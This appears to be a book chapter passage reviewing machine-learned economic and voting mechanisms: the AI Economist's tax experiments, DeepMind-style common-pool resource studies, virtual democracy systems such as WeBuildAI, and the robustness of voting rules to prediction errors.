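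### The AI Economist and its human experiment

The AI Economist, the learned tax planner mentioned earlier, uses learning players on a larger scale. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, trained the planner and its artificial workers together, and let the workers trade materials with each other. Each worker maximises a utility of the form

$$u=\frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}-L$$

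where *C* is the worker's coins after tax, *L* is the total labour, and a positive η makes each extra coin worth less than the last.

Workers in the simulation learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes, a strategy that would not appear in any record of untaxed behaviour. Suppose the tax rate is 60% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 20% on the rest. A worker who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 148 coins in tax, while one who earns 300 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 108.

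Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) write in the journal version of *The AI Economist* that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because workers and planner adapt to each other. This is partly right, since the simulated workers do respond to each new tax, which a fixed model of past behaviour can't do. But Lucas's remedy also requires the right preferences, and the researchers chose the workers' preferences. If real people value leisure or fairness differently, they will adapt to a new tax differently from the simulated workers. The researchers acknowledge that their simulations lack grounding in real-world data.

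The 2020 preprint includes an experiment with people recruited in the USA through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Groups of four moved characters around the same map and built houses for money. Each group was to play four five-minute episodes in random order: one without taxes, one with rates based on US federal income tax, one with rates from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and one with the learned taxes.

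The researchers had to simplify the game. They removed trading because none of their interfaces was usable enough, and they counted only building as labour, not moving or gathering. The screen showed players how many more houses they could profitably build. People earned less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three. They also replaced the live planner with a fixed tax schedule, nicknamed "Camelback" after its shape.

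The experiment did not allow trading, a central feature of the simulated economy, where low-skilled workers gathered materials and sold them to high-skilled builders. People also blocked others from reaching materials and trapped them in corners, which the artificial workers had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues think players did this partly because they couldn't trade.

The team ran two batches of sessions, one of 57 episodes with 58 participants and one of 68 episodes with 57 participants. In the first batch, they measured equality multiplied by productivity. The learned schedule did about as well as the Saez formula, and only its advantage over the untaxed economy was statistically significant. In the second batch, they measured average utility with extra weight on poorer players, and the learned schedule did significantly better than all three alternatives at the 5% level. The preprint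 plots a different measure for each batch, so it doesn't show whether either result held in the other batch.

The planner improved on the Saez formula by 16% in simulation, but the human experiment tested a simpler, fixed schedule that had been only competitive with the formula in simulation too. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people wiped out the planner's advantage. Zheng and colleagues also note that tax policies with more randomness transferred less well, which suggests that they already had some transfer results when they chose the schedule.

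The analysis excludes 14 of the 125 episodes because the group produced fewer than 1,000 coins. The team reasonably wanted to remove sessions with connection failures or idle players, but taxes also affect production. If a tax sometimes discouraged people so much that they stopped building, this rule would exclude its worst episodes. The preprint doesn't break down the exclusions by tax.

Each player's bonus was proportional to the utility they achieved after the deduction for labour, so the researchers were paying people to have the preferences they had assumed for the simulated workers. The experiment can show whether people pursue those preferences as competently as trained networks do, but not whether the preferences are realistic.

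The main text of the 2022 article contains no human experiment. It reports gains over the Saez formula only in simulations and states that its conclusions are not meant for the real world. Claims that the AI Economist's policy worked on people rely on the preprint.

### Living under unfinished mechanisms

Retraining on new human data deals with behaviour shift more directly than any assumption about preferences, but it requires people to play under each unfinished version of the mechanism. The first 73 groups in HCMD-zero played under a random mechanism, and none of the 414 groups whose games trained the mechanism played under the finished version. Participants in a short online game lose little by this, especially as they receive a minimum payment. With a tax or a pension, early participants could lose real income to improve a rule for others.

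Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is viable only where it is safe to gather data under "unfinished policies". They suggest ruling out harmful policies in advance or starting with a mechanism trained on simulated data. Both suggestions make the unfinished policies safer but somewhat hinder the search for a good one. Restricting the set of policies may exclude the best one, and a mechanism first trained on simulated data keeps the simulation's errors until data from real people corrects them.

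The number of refits needed depends on how strongly people react to the mechanism. In the coin example, each refit multiplies the distance to the stable point by ε. Reducing that distance to less than 1% of its original value takes three refits if ε is 0.2 and six if ε is 0.4. The more a mechanism influences people, the more refits designers would need, and the longer people would spend under changing rules.

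People in a real institution would also remember earlier versions of the rule. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same behaviour, whenever it is deployed. HCMD-zero came close to meeting this assumption by recruiting new people for every iteration, but taxpayers can't be replaced each year. People treated badly by an early version may distrust a later one that would have suited them, and their reaction would then depend on the order of the versions as well as on the current rule.

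People might also try to influence the training. Someone who will be subject to the finished rule could contribute less than usual under a draft, so that the player models predict lower contributions and the next version offers better terms. A participant who plays only once gains nothing by misleading the designers in this way. Balaguer and colleagues list strategic voting among the limitations of their method, and repeated retraining on the same population would give people a reason to contribute strategically too.

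## A mechanism that raised earnings but was liked less

Researchers trained HCRM and HCMD-zero to win votes, so the objective included players' approval as the voting models predicted it. In the common-pool study, Koster and colleagues trained a mechanism only to raise players' earnings. Real players earned more under its final version than under a simpler rule, but when asked afterwards, they rated the simpler rule more highly.

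### A pool that can run out

In the common-pool game, all the money comes from a single pool that players can use up, whereas in the public investment game they get a new endowment every round, whatever they did before. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, the mechanism offers some or all of it to four players, who each decide how much of their offer to keep or return. Every unit they return adds 1.4 units to the pool. If the pool falls to zero, it can't recover, and nobody earns anything more.

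The pool stays level if the group returns 1/1.4, or 71%, of what it receives. With a full pool, the players can then keep 57 units a round between them, about 14 each, for as long as the game lasts. A player who keeps a whole offer of 50 units earns three and a half times as much in that round, and most of the resulting loss falls on the other players. If the mechanism divides the next pool equally, each unit a player keeps lowers the pool by 1.4 units but that player's own next offer by only 0.35.

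Koster and colleagues took their three hand-written mechanisms from one formula. If *R* is the size of the pool, $c_i$ is what player *i* returned in the previous round and *C* is what the whole group returned, the player's next offer is

$$e_i=w\,\frac{R}{4}+(1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{C}$$

The weight *w* is 1 in the equal mechanism, 0 in the proportional one and 0.5 in the mixed one. A sample screen in the preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, shows a round in which every player received 50 units. One returned 28, one returned 14 and two returned nothing, so the pool fell from 200 to 58.8. The three mechanisms would then make these offers:

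| Mechanism | To the player who returned 28 | To the player who returned 14 | To each player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Mixed | 27.0 | 17.2 | 7.4 |
| Proportional | 39.2 | 19.6 | 0 |

Under the proportional mechanism, a player who returns nothing in one round receives nothing in the next. They then have nothing to return, so they are shut out for the rest of the game.

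### Training for earnings alone

The team fitted the contribution model to 537 recorded games. People had played 303 of them under a random mechanism or under the formula above, with a different *w* in each game, and 234 under a prototype of the learned mechanism. From the many versions of the network saved during training, the researchers kept four whose simulated groups earned a lot under hand-written mechanisms and little under the random one. Judging a network on whole games is better than choosing it by its next-move loss alone, but this criterion only checks that the pattern of play is plausible, without measuring how closely it matches people's play.

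The players in each simulated group were drawn at random from the four versions. This applies the remedy of training against several player models, although all four versions had learned from the same recordings.

The learned mechanism was a graph network like HCRM, but it also received the size of the pool, had a memory of earlier rounds, and could hold part of the pool back. Its objective was the total number of units that players kept:

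$$\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\,(e_{i,t}-c_{i,t})$$

A unit kept in round 40 counts as much as one kept in round 1, so the mechanism scores best when the pool survives. The objective does not depend on who keeps the units.

In Experiment 1, 640 people played for 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of the four mechanisms. Players did not know how long the game would last and were told that their pay would depend on their earnings up to a randomly chosen round, so they could not plan to take everything in the last round. The table shows how many games still had active players at the end and how unequal the players' total earnings were.

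| Mechanism | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players | Gini coefficient of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

The low Gini coefficients of the equal and mixed mechanisms are weak evidence in their favor, since players whose pool collapses early all earn similarly little. The proportional mechanism sustained the pool more often, but always lost at least one player in doing so.

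Koster and colleagues report that the learned mechanism produced about 150% more surplus than the proportional mechanism, the best of the other three. They don't give the averages in the text, but their rank test (z = 3.25) implies that a randomly chosen game under the learned mechanism would produce more surplus than a randomly chosen proportional game about 71% of the time. The learned mechanism kept all four players in the game only slightly more often than the mixed one did.

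The simulations had predicted these outcomes in the comparison of group totals described earlier. The researchers judged the match by eye. They drew contours around the simulated games and plotted the human games over them as dots, with separate plots for games that lasted and games that collapsed. If the contour threshold has its usual meaning in plotting software, the outermost line encloses about 99% of the simulated games, so a human game has to be very unusual to fall outside it. The plots can therefore rule out large errors, such as simulated players who keep cooperating where people stop, but a reader could easily miss an average that is off by 10%.

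Simulated games that could run for up to 1,000 rounds lasted an average of 271 rounds under the learned mechanism, 105 under the proportional one and 32 under the equal one. The standard deviations were nearly as large as the averages. These game lengths had no human counterpart, and the human games in Experiment 1 stopped at 40 rounds.

### Brief exclusion, then a generous offer

Under the learned mechanism, a player who returned too little typically received nothing for one to five rounds and then a larger offer than before. Koster and colleagues compare this to "generous tit-for-tat", a strategy in repeated games where a player punishes a defection but soon forgives it. The proportional mechanism resembles "grim trigger", where a player never forgives a defection.

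The mechanism also shared more equally when the pool was larger. To test whether the pool's size caused this, the researchers ran simulated games in which they told the mechanism the pool was between 0.1 and 6 times its true size. Its offers became about as unequal as the proportional mechanism's when the figure was a tenth of the true size, and more equal when the figure was inflated.

They also claim that the mechanism coaxes players into returning more by making generous offers, but their evidence for this is weaker. Their regression related each offer to the player's returns in the same round and in the four rounds on either side, and found the strongest link with the return in the same round. This result is compatible with coaxing but does not demonstrate it, because players cannot return more than they receive, so a larger offer permits a larger return whatever the player's attitude.

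### The formula behind the policy

The researchers then tried to write down the policy as a rule they could explain to players. They kept the hand-written formula but let *w* depend on the pool:

$$w=\left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{k}$$

They tried 101 values of *k* on the simulated players, from less than 0.01 to about 148, and chose 22, which produced the highest surplus. With such a high exponent, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The weight on equal sharing is 1 when the pool holds 200 units, 0.32 at 190, 0.10 at 180 and less than 0.01 at 160.

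This one line reproduces the brief exclusion. Suppose the pool holds 160 units and one player returned nothing in the last round. That player is next offered 0.3 units and can't return any of it, because players can only return whole units. The other three share the remaining 159.7 units. If they return 90% of it, the pool refills to 200, *w* rises to 1, and all four players receive 50 units, including the one just excluded. The team found that with lower exponents, returning players were offered too little to participate properly again.

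In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) found a related rule in a different setting. They trained a planner for networks in which each player belongs to several overlapping pools, and they too distilled it into mixtures of equal and proportional sharing. In regular networks the mixture depends on the available resources, and in uneven networks it depends on how many connections a pool's owner has. Resource-dependent sharing looks less like an accident of one game now that a separate group has arrived at it. But no people took part, and the artificial players update their strategies by a fixed rule that compares payoffs, so the result doesn't show how people would respond.

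### Predicting a mechanism that no one had played

Experiment 2 tested the formula, the proportional mechanism and the learned mechanism on people, with about 40 groups for each. The formula was a held-out mechanism, since the simulated players had not learned from any games played under it. In simulation, it did about as well as the learned mechanism.

Real groups confirmed this. They earned more under both the formula and the learned mechanism than under the proportional one. The difference between the formula and the learned mechanism was not statistically significant, but with 40 groups each, the test could have missed a moderate difference, so this does not show that they are equal. Earnings were also more equal under the formula than under either of the others.

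The prediction is impressive for two further reasons. The team had picked the formula as the best of 101 candidates in simulation, and although such selection tends to inflate a score, the formula still did well with people. The conditions had also changed, because people in Experiment 2 read a written explanation of their mechanism and the people in the original recordings had not.

Of the experiments covered so far, this one gives the best evidence that simulated participants can generalise to a new mechanism, though the mechanism was not very different from those in the recordings. In any single round, the formula's offer is a mixture of equal and proportional sharing. The recordings contained games with many such mixtures, but none in which the mixture changed with the pool during the game. A rule from outside this family, such as a lottery or a fixed quota, would have been a harder test.

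### Higher earnings and lower ratings

For Experiment 3, Koster and colleagues added 453 human games to the recordings, including games under the formula and the learned mechanism. They fitted new simulated players to all 990 games, trained a new mechanism on those players, and compared it with the formula, using 80 groups for each.

The retrained mechanism produced higher earnings (z = 2.35), while the formula produced a more equal division (z = 5.64). These values imply that a random game under the retrained mechanism earned more than one under the formula about 61% of the time, but was less equal about 76% of the time. The new simulated players had roughly predicted both results. This was a second test of how well they predicted results under a new learned mechanism, but the formula was no longer held out.

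At the end, each player rated the "manager", the game's name for the mechanism, by agreeing or disagreeing with eight statements on a five-point scale. Players rated the formula fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. Koster and colleagues say that players "unequivocally preferred" it.

The word "preferred" is imprecise here, because each group played under only one mechanism and rated only that one, so no player compared the two. In the HCRM elections, every voter had played under both mechanisms, and the vote affected which one they played under next, whereas a rating changed nothing for the player who gave it. Ratings within a group are probably correlated, as votes were. The article states that its tests of earnings treat each group as one observation, but it does not state this for the ratings.

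Inequality may explain the result. The results screen showed how much every player had kept so far, so people could see if someone was pulling ahead, and they could dislike this without caring about fairness. Suppose four players earn 700, 350, 300 and 250 units under one mechanism, and 420, 390, 360 and 330 under another. The group's total falls from 1,600 to 1,500 under the second mechanism, but three of the four players earn more. Players could then rate the formula higher on average purely out of self-interest. To separate self-interest from a concern for fairness, the researchers could have related each player's ratings to that player's own earnings, as they did with the votes for HCRM, but the article reports no such analysis.

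Players were also told much more about the formula than about the learned mechanism. They read that the formula's manager would give to everyone when the field of flowers (the pool) was full, and would favour those who had returned the most when it was nearly empty. For the learned mechanism, they read only its goal, which was for all players to make as much money as possible. The team deliberately made this message less informative. That difference alone might explain why people found the formula easier to understand, and perhaps why they found it fairer. Tacchetti and colleagues argue that transparency gives social policies legitimacy. A player who had read about the learned mechanism's goal and then received nothing for three rounds also had some reason to feel misled.

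The experiments can't separate the rule's effect on players' ratings from the effect of its description. Experiment 1 had no explanations, but it had no questionnaire either. Experiment 2 provides a partial check, because players also received a full explanation of the proportional mechanism. If a full explanation were enough to win approval, they should have rated that mechanism highly too. Its ratings appear in a supplementary figure, but the article does not discuss what they imply. A direct test would give some groups the formula with only a statement of its goal, and others the learned mechanism with a rough account of its brief exclusions and generous offers.

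A supplementary analysis in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* points to another possible cause. The learned mechanisms were more likely than the formula to exclude players who had just returned a sizeable amount. Under the formula, someone who returned at least a quarter of the group's total always gets at least a quarter of the pool, though that may be little if the pool is nearly empty. The learned mechanism would look arbitrary to a player who had cooperated and received nothing, and a better explanation might only have made the arbitrariness more obvious.

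### Three games in a row

Someone who finds a mechanism confusing at first may learn to use it. In Experiment 4, groups played three games in succession, 40 groups under the retrained mechanism and 40 under the proportional one. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. This time, players were paid for the whole game.

The retrained mechanism's earnings advantage grew with practice. A random group under it out-earned a random group under the proportional mechanism about 64% of the time in the first game, 82% in the second and 89% in the third (test statistics 2.22, 4.99 and 6.08). From the first game to the third, earnings rose under the retrained mechanism and fell under the proportional one. The fall is the more familiar pattern; *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* notes earlier findings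 that people play repeated resource games less sustainably over time.

The instructions may have contributed to the difference. Players under the proportional mechanism read that the pool would last if everyone kept 29% of each offer, but also that any one player could do better by keeping more. The team meant this information to help players, but it also pointed out the temptation to keep more. Groups under the retrained mechanism again read only about its goal.

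Experiment 4 did not include the formula, so it is unknown whether groups would also have improved under it. Players learned to earn more under the retrained mechanism, but they did not fill in the questionnaire, so it is unclear whether they came to like it.

### Behaviour and approval

The simulated players predicted how much groups would earn and how equally, but they could not predict the ratings because they modeled only contributions, not votes. A designer who used the simulation to maximize earnings would have chosen the retrained mechanism, and a test that recorded only what people did would have confirmed the choice. The researchers had to ask people to learn that they liked the formula better.

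Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people's stated preferences may not match the ones their behaviour reveals. Experiment 3 appears to show this, since players thought the formula was better at encouraging cooperation, but groups earned more under the retrained mechanism. The players could still have been right, because high total earnings do not prove that the whole group cooperated. One player who returns enough can keep the pool going while the others receive little.

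A voting model would be the obvious addition, but its data may need to include what players had read about the mechanism. The contribution model's only inputs were the offers, the returns and the size of the pool. A voting model with the same inputs would predict the same approval for a mechanism whether or not anyone had explained it, so it would miss any effect of the written explanation on the ratings.

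Designers could also add equality to the objective. When the team penalised inequality during training, simulated earnings became more equal as the penalty grew, but the total fell. They did not test these versions on people. Such a penalty should help if players disliked the retrained mechanism because it divided earnings unequally, but it would do little for players who couldn't tell why their offers had stopped.

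## Rules that count predicted ballots

Koster and colleagues needed simulated voters only to train HCRM. In another family of systems, called virtual democracy, the simulated voters stay in use. A model learns how each person tends to choose and predicts that person's ballot whenever a new decision comes up, and a voting rule counts the predicted ballots. The model needs some answers from every person it represents, unlike a general language model prompted to act as a voter. People then don't have to vote on decisions that arise a hundred times a day or must be made in a fraction of a second.

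### Dilemmas for a driverless car

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from the answers of 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars. In each question, a car's brakes have failed, and the visitor picks one of two outcomes, which kill different groups of people or animals. The researchers describe each outcome with 23 numbers, which cover whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many there are, both in total and of each of 20 types (woman, male executive, dog and so on).

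After collecting the answers, the team fits a set of 23 weights to each voter. If *x* and *z* are the descriptions of two outcomes and $\beta_i$ is the set of weights for voter *i*, the probability that this voter prefers *x* is

$$P_i(x\succ z)=\Phi\big(\beta_i\cdot(x-z)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal weighted scores each have a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 raises the chance to 84%. A car can't consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the team averages all the weights into a single summary model beforehand. The car then takes the outcome with the highest score under the average weights.

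No votes are counted at that point. However, the researchers prove that if a single model of this kind describes the whole population, the highest-scoring outcome would also win or tie under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for moving up someone's ranking. Plurality voting and the Borda count both meet these conditions.

Averaging the scores, however, can change the winner. Suppose A leads B by 1.5 in one voter's scores and trails by 0.6 in each of two others'. Two of the three voters prefer B, but A's average lead is 0.1, so the car picks A.

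The team could check the fitted voter models only on invented data, where they knew the true weights. With 20 voters, ten features and five options, the fitted models picked the same winner as the true weights in 84.3% of decisions after 30 comparisons per voter, and in 92.4% after 100. Moral Machine's visitors averaged about 14 comparisons. Many different sets of 23 weights will usually fit 14 answers perfectly, so each visitor's model must be rough.

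On the real data, Noothigattu and colleagues report that the summary model agreed with a Borda count of rankings sampled from the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten, over 3,000 test decisions. Both results are predictions, so high agreement shows only that averaging the individual models rarely changed the outcome. The researchers acknowledge that they can't test the individual models in this way, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen together. They expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out when the models are combined.

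### Food donations in Pittsburgh

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, applied the idea on a much smaller scale and checked it more directly with the people concerned. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. On busy days, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to needier areas would mean longer drives for volunteers.

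The project began with 23 participants, counting one couple as a single participant, drawn from staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. The people who eat the food did not take part. Each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients, described by factors such as travel time, local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. Thirteen of them later answered another 50 to 100 questions. The researchers fitted a model of the same type as the Moral Machine one to each person's answers, and also invited participants to write their own scoring rule.

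The team then tested both models on participants' answers to 50 new questions. A researcher showed participants how each model scored the options and where it had gone wrong, without revealing which model was which. Fifteen people got as far as choosing between the two, and ten of them picked the learned model. The table shows the average of the published accuracies in each group, for the 14 participants with results for both models.

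| Group | Participants | Learned model | Own scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2 | 92% | 77% |
| Recipient organisations | 5 | 85% | 78% |
| Donors | 2 | 82% | 68% |
| Volunteers | 5 | 77% | 82% |
| All | 14 | 83% | 78% |

The groups are very small, but the differences between individuals are too large to be chance. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% for one volunteer to 94% for a food pantry worker. As *WeBuildAI* notes, many participants had retrained the learned model after writing their rule, so the model had the advantage of reflecting their latest thinking.

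One participant chose his own rule, which matched 76% of his answers, over a learned model that matched 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case answers. Measuring accuracy against those answers assumes that they correctly show what he wants, which he would dispute.

For each donation, the chosen models rank all the recipients and the system combines the rankings with the Borda count. With *m* options, the one in position *k* on a ballot gets *m* − *k* points. Almost all participants thought some groups should count for more than others. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Three staff members took part, so each has about 15% of the votes, and an error in one of their models does far more harm than an error in a donor's.

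The system shows its top twelve recipients to a dispatcher, who makes the decision. The dispatcher can reject an absurd suggestion, but won't see a good recipient that prediction errors have pushed to 13th place. When Lee and colleagues ran the system on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without a loss of efficiency. This suggests that the policy does what the organisation hoped for, but not that it matches how the stakeholders would have voted. A direct test would be to have the stakeholders rank the recipients for some real donations and compare the combined result with the predicted one.

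### Why accuracy per voter is the wrong test

A high accuracy for individual ballots does not guarantee the right winner. Suppose 54% of a large electorate prefer A to B. Let *p* be A's true share, *a* the accuracy of the predictions for A's supporters, and *b* the accuracy for B's supporters. A's predicted share consists of the supporters whom the model gets right and the opponents whom it gets wrong:

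$$\hat p = p\,a+(1-p)(1-b)$$

| Accuracy for A's supporters | Accuracy for B's supporters | Overall accuracy | A's predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 52% |
| 70% | 73% | 71% | 50.2% |
| 70% | 90% | 79% | 42% |

When both sides are equally predictable, errors pull the result towards a tie but don't reverse it. A's lead over 50% shrinks from 4 points to 2. In the third row, the model predicts more people correctly than in the other two, but A loses heavily because the model wrongly gives B the votes of 30% of A's supporters, which is 16.2% of the electorate, and wrongly gives A only 4.6% of the electorate from B's supporters. The only change from the second row is that the model predicts B's supporters better, and as a result B wins even though A has more supporters.

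Noothigattu and colleagues' hope that noise cancels out is therefore justified only for errors that are equally likely on both sides. With 100 voters and 75% accuracy on both sides, A would fail to win about 36% of the time by chance alone, counting ties as failures. With 10,000 voters, that risk is negligible. But if the accuracies are 70% and 90%, A gets 42% of the predicted vote however many people the model covers.

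Models can easily be more accurate for one group than for another. B's supporters may have supplied more of the training data, or may choose based on something the researchers recorded, such as distance, while A's supporters care about something the researchers left out. In the food project, the learned models were on average 15 points more accurate for staff than for volunteers, which would skew the result if the two groups wanted different things.

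If real ballots are available for a sample of voters, designers can measure the accuracy for each side separately and correct the total:

$$p=\frac{\hat p-(1-b)}{a+b-1}$$

For the last row of the table, the correction gives (42.4 − 10)/60, or 54%. It requires accuracies measured on the same kind of decision, because a model may be biased towards B in one kind and towards A in another.

### Which voting rules tolerate prediction errors

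When there are many options, the choice of voting rule also affects how much prediction errors change the result. The choice hardly mattered in the Moral Machine system, because averaging had replaced the voters with a single model. The food project keeps its voters separate, and several of its researchers studied which rule to use. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) calls a rule robust if it is likely to give the same result on the predicted ballots as on the true ones.

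They assume that each voter *i* has a true ranking $\sigma_i^*$ and that the predicted ranking $\sigma_i$ is scattered randomly around it, according to a formula called the Mallows model:

$$P(\sigma_i\mid\sigma_i^*)=\frac{\varphi^{\,d(\sigma_i,\,\sigma_i^*)}}{Z}$$

Here *d* is the number of pairs of options that the two rankings order differently, *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one, and φ, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. With φ = 0.5, a ranking with one pair reversed is half as likely as the true one, and a ranking with two pairs reversed is a quarter as likely. The prediction puts a voter's first and second choices in the right order 67% of the time, the first and fifth 89% of the time, and the first and tenth 99% of the time. Most mistakes are therefore between options that the voter ranks close together, which is plausible for a system trained on pairwise comparisons.

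Under this assumption, the Borda count is robust. Let β be the accuracy for comparisons between a voter's first choice and the option in position κ. For any β above 50% and any positive ε, there is a constant *T* with the following property. If *s* is at least *T*κ log κ, and option *x* beats option *x*′ by at least 2*s* points per voter on the true ballots, then *x* also beats *x*′ on the predicted ballots with probability at least

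$$1-\varepsilon^{\,n}$$

where *n* is the number of voters. With ε below 1, the chance of a reversal shrinks exponentially as voters are added.

The proof uses the fact that a prediction rarely moves an option a long way. The chance that it moves an option at least *s* places in a given direction is at most $\varphi^s/(1-\varphi)$, which is 0.2% for ten places when φ = 0.5. For the option's average score to drop by *s* points, the moves on all *n* ballots must add up to *ns* places. The errors are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and each way of dividing those places among the voters has a probability of at most $\varphi^{ns}/(1-\varphi)^n$. The number of ways to divide them also grows with *n*, but if *s* is large enough, the probability shrinks faster. Since *x* leads by 2*s* points, the order can't reverse unless *x* drops by at least *s* or *x*′ gains at least *s*, each of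 which is very unlikely.

The theorem gives no guarantee for close contests. At φ = 0.5, the bound in the proof becomes useful only when the options are about 13 places apart on average, however many voters there are. Borda did much better than the bound in simulations with 100 voters and 40 options. No pair of options changed places when φ was 0.3 or less, and at higher noise levels reversals quickly became rare as the gap between options grew.

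Kahng and colleagues also prove that rules that follow pairwise majorities, including the Kemeny, Copeland and Schulze rules, are not robust. If most voters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, such a rule must rank them A, B, C. For any amount of noise and any choice of three or more options, there are elections in which every pairwise majority is large but the predicted ballots will almost certainly produce a different ranking.

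A version of their example shows why. Suppose there are ten options, and 54% of voters rank A first and B second, while the other 46% rank B first and A last, so a majority prefers A to B. With φ = 0.5, the model predicts this comparison correctly for 67% of the first group, who like both options, and for 99% of the second, who put them at opposite ends. A's predicted share against B is therefore 36%. The imbalance is the same as in the two-option example, but here the noise is equal for everyone, and accuracy differs because the second group distinguishes more strongly between A and B.

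The Borda count elects B on both the true and the predicted ballots in this election. On the true ballots, A averages 4.9 points per voter and B averages 8.5. The winner stays the same because Borda already takes account of how far apart voters place the options. Someone who thinks the majority's first choice should win would not consider B's win a success, so the theorem can't show which rule is best.

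The theory's weakest assumption is probably that the models' errors are independent. All the models in the food project use the same few factors. If every stakeholder also cares whether a recipient has a refrigerator, and no model includes this, all the models overrate the same recipients, and adding voters doesn't correct the error. Kahng and colleagues put the accuracy of the food models at about 90%, which is somewhat optimistic. The published results average 83% for the learned models, and 86% even if every participant gets the more accurate of their two models.

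### Group statements chosen by a predicted vote

The options can also be pieces of text. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) built a system called the Habermas Machine to help groups find a position their members can share. Participants write down their opinions on a question, and a language model drafts several candidate statements for the group. A model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and a voting rule uses the predicted rankings to pick one. Participants then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

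Predicting votes is useful here because people would need a long time to read and rank every draft. It is also safer here than in a driverless car, because the people whose votes the system predicts read the winning statement and can say if they dislike it.

The study's 5,734 participants met in small groups in the UK to discuss divisive subjects such as Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage and universal childcare. They preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators, and rated them as more informative, clearer and less biased. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were less divided after discussions mediated by the system, but not after merely sharing opinions. The comparison was needed because learning what the others thought might have been enough to bring people closer together.

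The researchers found that the system's statements "prominently incorporated dissenting voices", although using a predicted vote could have encouraged it to produce agreement by siding with the majority and leaving the minority out. They also warn that AI-assisted deliberation has risks and needs safeguards to keep debate fair and inclusive.

The preference for the system's statements is good evidence that the system works as a whole, but much weaker evidence that its predicted votes are accurate. A fluent language model might beat a human mediator even with a draft picked at random. To measure what the predicted vote contributes, researchers would need real participants to rank all the drafts, and could then compare the real winner with the predicted one and with a random choice. The result also depends on the human mediators' skill and how much time they had, as it did for the human referees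 who competed with HCRM.

Later commentators mostly accept the findings but question how broadly they apply. *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay on the Communications of the ACM's blog, calls them statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. People who argue face to face may come to understand or trust each other, and a well-received statement does not prove that this has happened. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that there has been much speculation but relatively little empirical work on how well language models perform such tasks.

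### Neural networks trained as voting rules

In the systems described so far, people wrote the voting rule and the computer learned to predict the ballots. Other researchers use artificial ballots to train a neural network to be the rule. *Learning to Elect* (Anil and Bao, 2021) trains networks that take a set of ballots and return a winner. Like HCRM's graph network, these networks give the same result regardless of the order in which the voters appear. They learned to imitate existing rules, including plurality, Borda, Kemeny and Copeland, and found nearly optimal rules for several measures of the voters' total welfare.

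For an imitation task, the program generates random ballots, computes the winner under the rule to be copied, and trains the network to give the same answer. Because the rule determines the correct answer exactly, the network's accuracy measures how well it has learned the calculation. It doesn't measure whether voters would like the result.

To train a network for welfare, the program first draws a utility for each voter and candidate, a number for how much the voter would benefit if that candidate won. It ranks the candidates by these numbers to produce the ballots, and rewards the network for choosing winners with a high total utility. The best rule depends on the distribution of utilities. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If the utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a voter's first, second and third choices have average utilities of 0.75,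 0.5 and 0.25. B is then the best winner, with an expected total of 3 against 2.75 for A. If voters instead care only about getting their first choice, A is best, with three first choices to B's two. The ballots are the same in both cases, so the network has to learn from the artificial utilities which winner is better. Anil and Bao found that their rules still worked well on artificial voters with utility distributions and election sizes that were absent from training.

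Artificial ballots can differ from real ones in ways that affect the winner. The simplest generator makes every ranking equally likely. In an election with 1,000 such voters, the share who prefer one candidate to another is typically within 2 points of 50%, so nearly every head-to-head contest is close. With three candidates and many voters, about 9% of these elections contain a cycle, so no candidate beats both of the others. If voters rank candidates by their distance along a left–right scale, a cycle can't occur (apart from ties). The Mallows model gives more realistic ballots by scattering them around a shared ranking, but it leaves out parties, tactical voting and people who rank only one or two candidates. Researchers studying rules that elect committees have found differences between the winners on generated data and those on real data.

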